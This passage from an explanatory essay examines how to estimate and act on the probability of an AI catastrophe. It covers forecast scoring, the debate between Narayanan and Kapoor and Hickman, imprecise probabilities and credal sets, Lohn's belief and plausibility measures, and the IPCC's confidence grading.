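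The numbers are so large because the forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. With the log score, the perfect forecaster gains an average of 0.000025 points per question, while luck moves the score on a single question by about half a point. Because the two forecasters are predicting different events, one may also have had an easier set. The essay's figures are orders of magnitude, 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, where ε is the 1% floor. Including the constants raises them to about 2 billion and 2 trillion.

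Forecasting tournaments usually give everyone the same questions, though, and that changes the result enormously. On every event with a true probability above 1%, the two forecasts are identical and the luck cancels exactly. Only the events below 1% matter. For one of these, with true probability *p*, the perfect forecaster's expected advantage under the log score is

*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε))

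Averaged over values of *p* from 0 to ε, this is about ε/4, or 0.0025. The variance of the difference between the two scores is also about ε/4. For a 95% chance of being ahead after *n* questions, the average advantage must be 1.645 times its standard error, so

*n* = 1.645² × (ε/4) / (ε/4)² ≈ 10.8/ε ≈ 1,080

Only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%, so a mixed set must be a hundred times larger than a set containing only such questions. For the Brier score, the average advantage is ε²/3 and the variance is about ε³/3, which gives *n* ≈ 8.1/ε.

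| Forecasts needed from each person | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different events, as in the essay | about 100 million | about 1 trillion |
| Same events, true probabilities from 0 to 1 | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |
| Same events, all with true probabilities below 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |

The last two rows use a bell-curve approximation, which is rough here because only about five of the 1,080 events would happen. A more exact calculation raises these figures by about a quarter. Even so, a large forecasting site could post a thousand or so questions about unlikely events, so a 1% floor is detectable in principle.

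A much lower floor would be harder to detect. To detect that a forecaster never gives a probability below 1 in 10,000, we would need about 108,000 events that are all less likely than that, because several of them still have to happen. Real forecasters also make other mistakes, which bring back some of the noise that cancelled out in the example.

Researchers can test forecasts of rare events without waiting for the events by building simulated worlds in which they know the true probabilities. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports tests of 24 AI models in such worlds. For rare events with an average true probability of 1.5%, the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, and no model beat a constant answer of 5%. More capable models exaggerated less, and the size of the error depended on how the researchers asked the question. Human forecasters may behave differently, but the models showed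 the kind of exaggeration that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. Statisticians have also developed checks, such as those in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), that can show whether forecasts give extreme outcomes too much or too little probability.

None of this shows that anyone can forecast an AI catastrophe. Doing well on a thousand unlikely questions about coups and bank failures shows skill only at forecasting those kinds of events. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the prediction, because forecasting elections doesn't test knowledge of aliens. Forecasters can't be tested on a thousand AI catastrophes instead, because no such set exists. In the tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range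 risk.

### Which way the estimates might lean

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of AI risk are too high. Many people enter AI research because they believe it will change the world, and then work among others who believe the same. They say that stating a high "p(doom)" (probability of an AI catastrophe) has become a way to show commitment in the AI safety community. They also think people who already worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting.

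It is reasonable to suspect selection bias in surveys of AI researchers. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares them to surveys of philosophers of religion, most of whom are theists although most philosophers are not. People who find a subject important are more likely to study it, and perhaps more likely to answer a survey about it. But selection could also lower the risk estimates, because people who expect AI to kill everyone may refuse to help build it, and many who do build it have money and careers that depend on its success.

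Narayanan and Kapoor think the log score gives an unsure forecaster reason to report the higher end of the plausible range. A forecaster who gives a rare event zero probability and then sees it happen receives an infinite penalty. Less extreme underestimates are also penalized more than comparable overestimates. Giving one in a million to an event whose true probability is 1% adds an average of 0.082 points to the penalty, while giving 1% to a one in a million event adds 0.010.

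Scoring rules give a forecaster reason to report the mean of the probabilities they consider plausible. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million scores best, on average, by reporting about 0.5%. This also holds under the Brier score, which, unlike the logarithmic score, has no infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that scoring rules reward the mean, but suggest that the median may be closer to what people intuitively call a belief. That is a fair warning to anyone who reads the figure as a typical guess, but a decision based on expected value should use the mean, so this incentive does not inflate the risk.

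The scoring rule could not have had much direct effect on the tournament's long-range forecasts, since the organisers paid people to predict one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that future participants can start from the tournament's published medians and make small adjustments. The estimates might then converge without anyone having learned anything about AI.

They mention that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but find these less persuasive and set them aside. They argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom, and that people use high estimates to justify restrictions. Placing the burden there may be a sound rule for making law, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low. A comparison of AI with asteroids needs to account for errors in both directions.

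There is also some evidence that the risk estimates are too low. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both groups in the tournament, the superforecasters and the AI experts, underestimated AI progress, so they may have underestimated the danger too. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust the superforecasters' lower risk estimates over the AI experts', because trained forecasters have often been more accurate than specialists elsewhere. In the tournament, though, neither group has so far been clearly more accurate.

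### Hickman's defence of numbers in policy

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, answered the essay a month later in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman begins by pointing out that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write of policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", and readers could take "negligible" to mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. In an old study, 23 NATO officers interpreted such phrases very differently.

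Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this objection and answer that people misread numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would reserve that label for someone whose figure was about a thousand times lower. A number may therefore fail to convey how worried someone is, but Khan's does convey what she believes, and it let Narayanan and Kapoor see at once how far they disagreed with her.

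Hickman also values numbers because they show how people respond to evidence. In Hickman's example, one person puts the existential risk from AI at 1 in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack shutting down the US power grid for a day at 1%. A second person puts them at 10% and 80%. After such an attack happens, the first person raises their estimate of the existential risk to 1 in 1,000 and the second to 10.2%.

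The first of these changes breaks the rules of probability. Learning that a 1% event has happened can multiply another credence by at most 100, so the first person can go no higher than 1 in 10,000. The slip rather helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the two people had said "very unlikely" and "quite possible".

Hickman's real-world example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the winter before it, some articles predicted an invasion and others ruled one out. Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. A policymaker following those numbers would have had a useful warning. But the question had an answer within weeks, and forecasters could watch troops gathering at the border. Nobody agrees on what the equivalent signs would be for AI.

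Hickman concedes that, for policymakers, the exact spread of p(doom) forecasts matters less than finding the events that would come before a catastrophe and deciding how much risk is acceptable. But while Narayanan and Kapoor would leave AI out of the comparison, Hickman argues that a robust case for a very unlikely disaster is less relevant to decisions than a rich body of speculative cases for a larger one. This holds only if the speculative cases are at least partly independent, because ten arguments that all assume AI systems will seek power are not much better than one.

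### Unreliable does not mean low

If nobody can estimate the risk, we can't say that it is small. Alexander made this point against the economist Tyler Cowen in 2023, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is concluding that because we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. There is no base rate for such visits, but few people would conclude from this that we are safe.

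We also can't get a reliable estimate by listing a hundred things the aliens might want, including killing us, and giving each a 1% chance. The items need not be equally likely, and doubling the list would halve the estimate without changing the danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the plain form of the fallacy, since they say governments should act and should choose policies that work for a range of possible risks. But they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. To know that, they would need to compare the risk with and without restrictions, and their own argument makes such comparisons very hard to support.

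The AI Futures Project draws a parallel with early March 2020, when some commentators saw Covid-19 cases growing exponentially and expected a pandemic, while others trusted base rates and thought the worst cases unlikely. The people who extrapolated were right. The group admits that this is one favourable example, and that other scares, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, proved unfounded. The example still shows that treating a lack of proof as a low probability can be a mistake.

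### Acting without the numbers

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe how governments could act without estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle whether it is. One of their examples is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the question. They contrast this with nuclear war, where they think most of the uncertainty will remain until events unfold.

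A speculative risk in this sense can have excellent evidence behind it, as the 2% estimate for asteroid YR4 did. Calling AI risk speculative therefore doesn't explain why AI estimates deserve less trust than asteroid estimates. The AI Futures Project also doubts that nuclear war is so different from AI risk, because forecasters disagree about both. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%.

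The practical proposal is stronger. Governments should build resilience, meaning society's capacity to absorb a shock and keep working (not the resilience of a credence). Much of this consists of "no regret" policies that help whatever AI turns out to be, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, and transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems. Governments should also gather evidence as a goal in itself, for instance by monitoring how people misuse AI. People can favour these measures without deciding whether the risk is 1 in 10 or 1 in a million, and the AI Futures Project supports many of them.

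In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of measures that act before any harm has appeared, burden companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they require. They prefer screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws. In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to pursue this approach (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). They say society needs evidence on, among other things, whether AI could come to improve itself.

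Some choices still depend on how likely a catastrophe is. The 2025 essay recommends, cautiously, a further set of policies that includes encouraging open releases of AI models. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that these would help if AI remains a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Suppose such a policy brings a benefit *B* in the normal case and a harm *C* in the other, and that the harmful case has probability *p*. The policy is worth adopting, on expected value, only if

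*p* < *B* / (*B* + *C*)

If the harm would be 99 times as large as the benefit, *p* must be below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody knows *B* or *C* either, and that restricting AI to a few companies could itself make a catastrophe more likely by creating single points of failure. Citizens can examine the second argument, as they ask of any policy, but it is also a judgement about the risk from future AI, with no reference class or tested model to support it.

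## Ranges instead of single numbers: imprecise probabilities

A person who cannot defend any single probability of an AI catastrophe may still be able to defend a range. The theory of imprecise probability is about how to reason and choose using ranges. Much of the interest in it goes back to bets that Daniel Ellsberg described in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961).

### Ellsberg's urn

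An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person chooses between bets 1 and 2, and then between bets 3 and 4.

| Bet | Pays $100 if the ball is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 1/3 |
| 2 | black | between 0 and 2/3 |
| 3 | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| 4 | black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2 and bet 4 to bet 3. Both times they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know. But no single set of probabilities fits both preferences. Let *r*, *b* and *y* be the person's credences in red, black and yellow. Someone who maximises expected value and prefers bet 1 to bet 2 must have

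*r* > *b*

If they also prefer bet 4 to bet 3, they must have

*b* + *y* > *r* + *y*

which means that *b* > *r*. Both can't be true.

People sometimes make these choices deliberately. Leonard Savage made them and stood by them after reflection, even though they break his own axioms of rational choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) mentions what may be a simpler explanation, that people suspect a trick because anyone who offers a bet on an urn with unknown contents may know something about them. It also cites experiments suggesting that the pattern is rarer than most writers assume.

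### Credal sets and the case for them

A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one person's opinion. Philosophers often picture it as a committee whose members each assign a precise probability to every event. An event's lower probability is the lowest that any member assigns it, and its upper probability is the highest.

For Ellsberg's urn, every member of the set assigns red a probability of 1/3. Black and yellow each have a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 2/3. The set contains more information than these ranges, because the probabilities of black and yellow add up to 2/3 in every member.

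A person with this credal set might judge each bet by its lowest expected value, which is $33 for bet 1, $0 for bet 2, $33 for bet 3 and $67 for bet 4. The person would therefore choose bet 1 over bet 2 and bet 4 over bet 3, as many people do.

The main argument for credal sets is that limited evidence does not justify a precise probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, collects several statements of this view before arguing against it. The philosopher Isaac Levi wrote that on some evidence a precise judgement would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The statistician Peter Walley thought that lack of evidence was the most important source of imprecision. The philosopher James Joyce argued that people with incomplete or ambiguous evidence should refrain from assigning precise probabilities, instead of dividing their credence evenly among the possibilities.

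Sometimes the evidence doesn't support any single probability, and more computing power wouldn't help. In Elga's example, a stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a smaller tube of toothpaste. This evidence doesn't point to 18%, 54% or any other number as the probability that the next object is toothpaste.

Scott Alexander gives heads a 50% probability for both a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias. Joyce would keep 50% for the fair coin but could give the other a range from 0 to 100%. Such a range differs from a weighted set of models, which a person can average into a single probability. Advocates of credal sets would say that our evidence about AI may not support any particular weights.

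### Three decision rules

With a credal set, each option has a range of expected values, and the ranges for different options can overlap. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several rules for choosing, including these:

- **Worst-case expected value**, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989. Choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest.
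- **E-admissibility**, Levi's rule. An option is permissible if it has the highest expected value according to at least one probability in the set.
- **Maximality**, which Walley developed. An option is permissible unless some single alternative has a higher expected value according to every probability in the set.

E-admissibility and maximality always give the same result when there are only two options, but they can differ when there are more, as in this simplified version of Troffaes's example. Suppose we know only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%.

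| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected value | Best if the chance of heads is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4 | $0 | $1.12 | above 67% |
| B | $0 | $4 | $1.20 | below 40% |
| C | $3 | $2 | $2.28 | between 40% and 67% |
| D | $2.35 | $2.35 | $2.35 | never |

The worst-case rule selects D, the sure payment. E-admissibility permits A, B and C but forbids D, because no chance of heads makes D the best option. Maximality permits all four, because no single bet beats D across the whole range. As evidence narrows the range, E-admissibility and maximality permit fewer options. The worst-case rule usually selects one option even when a person knows nothing.

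### Choosing between two programmes

Suppose a government can pay for one of two programmes that cost the same. One would cut the risk of extinction from natural hazards by a tenth, and the other would cut the risk from AI by a tenth. The government thinks the natural risk is between 0.00001 and 0.00012 per century and the AI risk is between 0.000001 and 0.1.

The upper limit for natural risk follows from the two-million-year survival of the genus *Homo*, at a likelihood of 0.1. The other limits are illustrative. The AI range starts near the bottom of the trimmed forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and ends at 1 in 10, Ord's figure for the broader outcome of existential catastrophe.

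| Natural risk | AI risk | Risk removed by natural programme | Risk removed by AI programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.00012 | 0.000001 | 0.000012 | 0.0000001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.000001 | 0.01 |
| 0.00012 | 0.1 | 0.000012 | 0.01 |

Under the worst-case rule, the government funds whichever programme leaves the lower maximum total risk. Adding the two risks together is accurate enough here. The maximum total is 0.100108 if the government funds the natural programme and 0.09012 if it funds the AI programme, so under this rule it funds the AI programme.

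The government could instead rank the programmes by the minimum risk each is guaranteed to remove. The natural hazard programme removes at least 0.000001 of risk, while the AI programme might remove only a tenth as much. By this ranking, the government would fund the natural hazard programme.

Both methods are cautious, but they use different worst cases. Under the worst-case rule, the government assumes that AI is very dangerous, in which case the AI programme does a lot of good. Under the other ranking, it judges each programme by the least risk that programme might remove. If each risk had a single probability, the two methods would always rank the programmes the same way, because the programme that removed more risk would also leave less risk behind.

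E-admissibility and maximality permit either programme, because the AI programme is better whenever the AI risk is higher than the natural risk, and the ranges allow the AI risk to be higher or lower. A government using these rules would need another reason to choose between the programmes, perhaps from a search for robust plans.

If new evidence ruled out any AI risk below 0.0002, the AI programme would remove at least 0.00002 of risk, and the natural programme would remove at most 0.000012. The AI programme would then get the funding under every rule, including the ranking by guaranteed improvement. The same would happen with any lower limit above 0.00012, or about 1 in 8,300.

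The upper limit for AI did not change. Under E-admissibility or maximality, this choice depends on whether the AI risk could be below about 1 in 8,300 per century, not on whether it could be as high as 1% or 10%. If only the 200,000 years of our own species count as evidence, the upper limit for natural risk is ten times higher, and the lower limit for AI would have to be above 0.0012, or about 1 in 830.

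### Turning down a sure gain

Elga argues that nobody can give a satisfactory account of how to act on a range of probabilities. Suppose a person's probability for some claim runs from 10% to 80%, and a bookmaker offers two bets in quick succession. The person knows about both in advance and cares only about money.

| | Claim true | Claim false | Range of expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | lose $10 | win $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
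| Second bet | win $15 | lose $10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 | $5 |

Either bet alone could have a negative expected value, so E-admissibility and maximality permit the person to refuse each one. But someone who refuses both gives up a guaranteed $5.

A person could avoid this by betting according to the midpoint of the range, 45%, but Elga points out that doing so defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too thin to justify a credence of 45%, it is also too thin to justify paying exactly $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true.

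Another proposal is that refusing the first bet should narrow the range, so that the person then accepts the second. But by the same reasoning, someone who puts on a raincoat should become more confident of rain. A third proposal is to let the person refuse either bet but not both. However, the second bet offers the same money whether or not the person has refused the first.

Elga originally thought the argument also defeated the worst-case rule. Sahlin and Weirich defended the rule in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga accepted the correction in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). A person who follows the rule can reason backwards from the second bet. If they accept the first bet, they will accept the second too, because that turns a worst-case expected loss of $5 into a certain gain of $5. If they refuse the first, they will also refuse the second and end up with nothing,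 so they choose to accept both.

The worst-case rule has a different flaw, which Elga also notes. It sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. That would make it awkward for AI policy, where research might show whether the danger is large or small.

Some defenders of the more permissive rules accept that a rational person may refuse both bets. Others say that a good account of belief doesn't have to supply a good decision rule. The second reply does little to help a government that wants to use ranges to make decisions.

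### Ranges that widen and ranges that barely move

New evidence can turn a precise credence into a very wide range, even though more evidence ought to make a person's opinion more definite. The philosopher Roger White described such a case in 2010. You know nothing about some claim, but a friend knows whether it is true. The friend writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend then paints over the heads and tails markings so that you can't tell which side is which, and tosses the coin. It lands with the claim facing up.

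Before looking, you gave heads a probability of exactly one half. Now that you see the claim face up, you know the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Your probability for heads should therefore equal your probability for the claim, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the denial had landed face up, your range for heads would also have become 0 to 1. This widening is called dilation. White objected that if you know your probability will become a wide range whatever you see, it should have been a wide range from the start.

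Defenders reply that each member of the committee updates correctly. A member who is 90% sure of the claim has good evidence for heads, and one who is 90% sure it is false has good evidence for tails. The two possible observations also leave you with different credal sets, even though the range for heads is the same. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but dilation still matters for anyone who uses the width of a range to show the quality of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a range can be narrow because of a symmetry, such as a fair coin's, rather than a large body of evidence. A range can also be wide because two good witnesses disagree.

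The opposite problem is that a very wide range may never narrow. If *p* is the credence of one committee member and the evidence is *L* times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, that member's new credence is

*Lp* / (*Lp* + 1 − *p*)

As *p* runs from 0 to 1, the result does too, so someone who starts with the full range still has it after any amount of ordinary evidence.

Walley thought this was a fair consequence of claiming to know nothing, and pointed out that people can learn if they start with a range slightly narrower than the full one. The AI range in the two-programme example is one of these. Suppose a warning sign appears that is ten times as likely if an AI catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The range moves from 0.000001–0.1 to about 0.00001–0.53. Every probability in the range has risen, but the top is still over 50,000 times the bottom.

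Settling the choice in favour of AI would take evidence that is more than 120 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if none is, and settling it in favour of natural hazards would take evidence that favours no catastrophe by a factor of over 11,000. Evidence that strong is hard to get for an event with no precedent.

### Scoring a range and choosing its limits

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty in forecasters who give single probabilities, because they expect the best score when they report what they believe. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) reviews earlier proofs that no ordinary scoring rule can do the same for ranges. Different probabilities within a range can imply different best-scoring reports, so the forecaster has no clear reason to prefer the honest one.

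The person who will use the forecast has some method for turning a range into a decision, such as averaging or preparing for the worst. If forecasters knew the method, they could report any range that led to the same result. With averaging, for example, 50–70% and 40–80% both give 60%. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues have the user tell forecasters only how likely each method is, then choose one at random for scoring. They prove that forecasters then do best only by reporting their true range. This solves the incentive problem in theory, but scoring still requires an outcome, so it can't be used for forecasts of human extinction.

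Critics also object that the limits of a range are arbitrary, because someone who can't justify one precise number now has to justify two. In the two-programme example, whether the rules agree depends on how the lower limit for AI is set. The rules disagree if the limit comes from the tournament's trimmed forecasts, but they all favour funding AI if it is the lower quartile of its AI experts' forecasts, 0.25%.

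Lyon (2017) suggests giving credences vague boundaries, so that a probability can belong to the set to some degree. This describes a hesitant person's state of mind better than a sharp limit does, but it raises the question of how to set the degrees. A more practical reply is that exact limits often don't matter. Someone who is unsure whether the lower limit for AI should be 0.001 or 0.002 can fund the AI programme either way.

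### When large choices stay undecided

The two-programme example assumed that each programme works. If people are also unsure whether a programme does good or harm, ranges may fail to settle even choices that look easy. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, makes this argument with two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation arranges treats for seriously ill children at about $7,500 each. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets and, by one estimate, saves a young child's life for about $4,500. The second looks like the better choice.

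But saving lives also affects population size, which in turn affects economic growth, the environment and the pace of invention. The evidence is mixed on whether fewer child deaths lead to a larger or smaller population, and people disagree about which would be better. These changes might slightly raise or lower the risk of human extinction. If the long-term future matters enormously, even a tiny change in that risk could outweigh the lives saved today. Mogensen thinks a reasonable credal set probably includes at least one probability function on which Make-A-Wish does more good. If so, under maximality, someone who cares only about doing good has no preference between the two charities.

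Mogensen suspects that the same applies to efforts to reduce extinction risk from AI or engineered organisms, because there is little evidence that they succeed. In the two-programme example, suppose the AI programme might cut the AI risk by a tenth but might also raise it by a hundredth. If the risk is 0.1, the programme could lower it to 0.09 or raise it to 0.101. E-admissibility and maximality would then permit either programme, however high the lower limit on the AI risk was.

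The argument depends on how wide the credal set should be, which Mogensen admits to judging by intuition. Mogensen claims only that nobody has ruled out maximality, not that it is correct, and is inclined to believe the usual conclusions about which charities do the most good. Critics think an approach must be mistaken if it can't recommend saving a child's life over granting a wish. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis, 2023) instead treats such uncertainty as precise credences with low resilience.

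### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, proposes another way to separate ignorance from chance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recommends two measures from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and *plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

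Lohn explains imprecise probabilities with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, of which one has a star and two are blank. Since you know of one star, your Belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the unseen sides are like the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3. If you had seen every side, all three numbers would be equal.

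An expert's opinion about AI can take the same form, as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates the probability as

C / (C + N)

A probability of 25% could then come from an expert with C at 0.25, N at 0.75 and no ignorance, or from one with C at 0.001, N at 0.003 and ignorance of 0.996. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

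Lohn uses this to reconsider the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, giving the estimates as 25% for the concerned group and 0.1% for the skeptical group. Mathematically, both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and differ only over the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Lohn doesn't think they agreed about the evidence for it, since the concerned group gave more weight to cases in which more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones. But nobody asked the participants the questions that would have shown where they differed.

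In Lohn's main worked example, one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The combined result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

Suppose first that one expert gives catastrophe a weight of 0.15 and the other gives it 0.20, and that both assign the rest of their weight to no catastrophe. The experts agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03, and on no catastrophe with 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the rest, so Belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 / 0.71, or about 0.042.

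If the remainders are ignorance instead, the two experts' estimates don't conflict. The only part of the total that doesn't support catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so the Belief in catastrophe is 0.32. Lohn also considers an analyst who treats each expert as only 30% reliable and counts the other 70% as ignorance.

| What the experts' remainders mean | Method of combining | Belief | Plausibility |
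|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

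Dempster's and Yager's rules assume that the experts are independent, so they count each opinion as new evidence. Logarithmic pooling, which works somewhat like an average, suits experts who have interpreted the same evidence differently. It is probably the better choice for AI, where experts often read the same papers and know one another's arguments.

Belief varies about tenfold in this table, although both experts start with the same certainty of catastrophe in every row. Lohn accepts that it is an important shortcoming that the several methods give such different results, and that some of them can produce paradoxes. Experts have also had less practice judging Belief and Plausibility than probability, and the new numbers are still attempts to "quantify the unknowable". Lohn hopes there will never be enough AI catastrophes to show which approach is more accurate, and defends the measures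 mainly as an aid to thinking and communication.

Another problem with the formula for probability is that it leaves out ignorance. An expert with C at 0.15, N at zero and ignorance of 0.85 gets a probability of 100%, but few people who said they were 15% certain of a catastrophe would accept that figure. The formula works for the die only if we assume that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones, and we have no comparable reason to think that unknown facts about AI resemble the known ones.

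Lohn's practical recommendation, which doesn't depend on the formula, is that policymakers should keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The answers to the second question would differ sharply between asteroids and AI. For an asteroid over 1 km, the Plausibility of extinction this century can't be higher than the 1 in 120,000 chance of an impact. An expert on AI might have only weak evidence in either direction, and so report a Belief near zero and a Plausibility near one. A government with those answers would understand the evidence better, but it would still need a decision rule to choose which programme to fund.

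## Grading the evidence and planning under deep uncertainty

Lohn advises asking experts how strong their evidence is as well as how likely they think a catastrophe is. Climate scientists already do something similar when they grade each finding so that readers know how far to trust it. Some planners go further and look for policies that would work tolerably well whether or not the estimate is right. A low grade is a reason to prefer such policies, because they depend less on the estimate.

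### Likelihood and confidence in climate reports

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for governments, and its authors have to combine measurements, models and expert opinion in one report. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives them two separate scales.

The first is for likelihood, which is the probability of an outcome.

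| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The second scale is for confidence and has five levels, from very low to very high. To choose a level, authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. Confidence is separate from probability, so we can say with very high confidence that a given ticket in a fair lottery is exceptionally unlikely to win.

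Under the guidance, authors should normally use the likelihood scale to give an event's probability only if their confidence is high or very high. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only that, without a confidence level or probability.

The chance of an impact by an asteroid over 1 km wide this century would easily qualify for a numerical estimate, but the chance that such an impact would kill everyone would not. Mastrandrea and colleagues advise authors to consider grading a cause and its effect separately, which would show this difference, whereas a single entry for extinction by asteroid hides it.

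An AI estimate could qualify in principle, because the guidance accepts expert surveys as a basis for likelihood. But the trimmed forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ranged from about 1 in a million to 37%, so agreement is low, and the evidence is limited. Ord's 1 in 10 would therefore become "limited evidence, low agreement". AI would still appear in the table, because the guidance encourages authors to describe extreme outcomes in words when they can't quantify them. It also tells them not to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, which rules out Alexander's 50% for a question we know nothing about.

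The IPCC's words for likelihood are too coarse for comparing threats to humanity. Ord's 1 in a million for asteroids, his 1 in 10,000 for supervolcanoes and the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI would all count as "exceptionally unlikely", although the largest is 3,800 times the smallest. A table of such threats needs numbers where the evidence supports them, which is also the preference stated in the IPCC's guidance.

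### Three meanings of confidence

A single grade can also hide important differences. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) argues that people who call an estimate "low confidence" may mean any of three things.

The first is that the available evidence is unreliable. Friedman and Zeckhauser measure this by how much a judgement still depends on what the analyst believed before seeing evidence about the case. A doctor who says that a patient probably doesn't have a rare disease is relying on a prior belief if the only reason is that the disease is rare, but not if the patient has had a full set of tests. The number of sources matters less than intelligence agencies' guidelines suggest, because one decisive source can be enough.

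The second is a wide range of reasonable opinion. Climate modellers may have detailed evidence and still reach different answers because they use different models. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, the head of the CIA team hunting him put the chance that he was there at 95%, while the agency's deputy director said 60%. The deputy director had worked on the mistaken assessments of Iraq's weapons and had become wary of circumstantial evidence.

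The third is responsiveness to new information, meaning how much the estimate is likely to change with further study. It resembles resilience but depends on practical limits such as time and money. It matters most when the choice is between acting now and waiting. By spring 2011 analysts had run out of feasible ways to learn more about the compound, and its occupants might leave, so President Obama ordered the raid. In 2007 analysts had better evidence that a site in Syria was a military nuclear reactor, but President Bush chose not to bomb it, partly because the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon and there was time to learn more.

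These distinctions separate the asteroid and AI figures more clearly than one grade could:

| | Asteroid over 1 km, this century | Existential catastrophe from AI, this century |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of evidence | High for the chance of impact, low for what it would do to humanity | Low, because the answer depends heavily on the prior or reference class |
| Range of reasonable opinion | Narrow for the impact, wide for the chance of extinction | Very wide |
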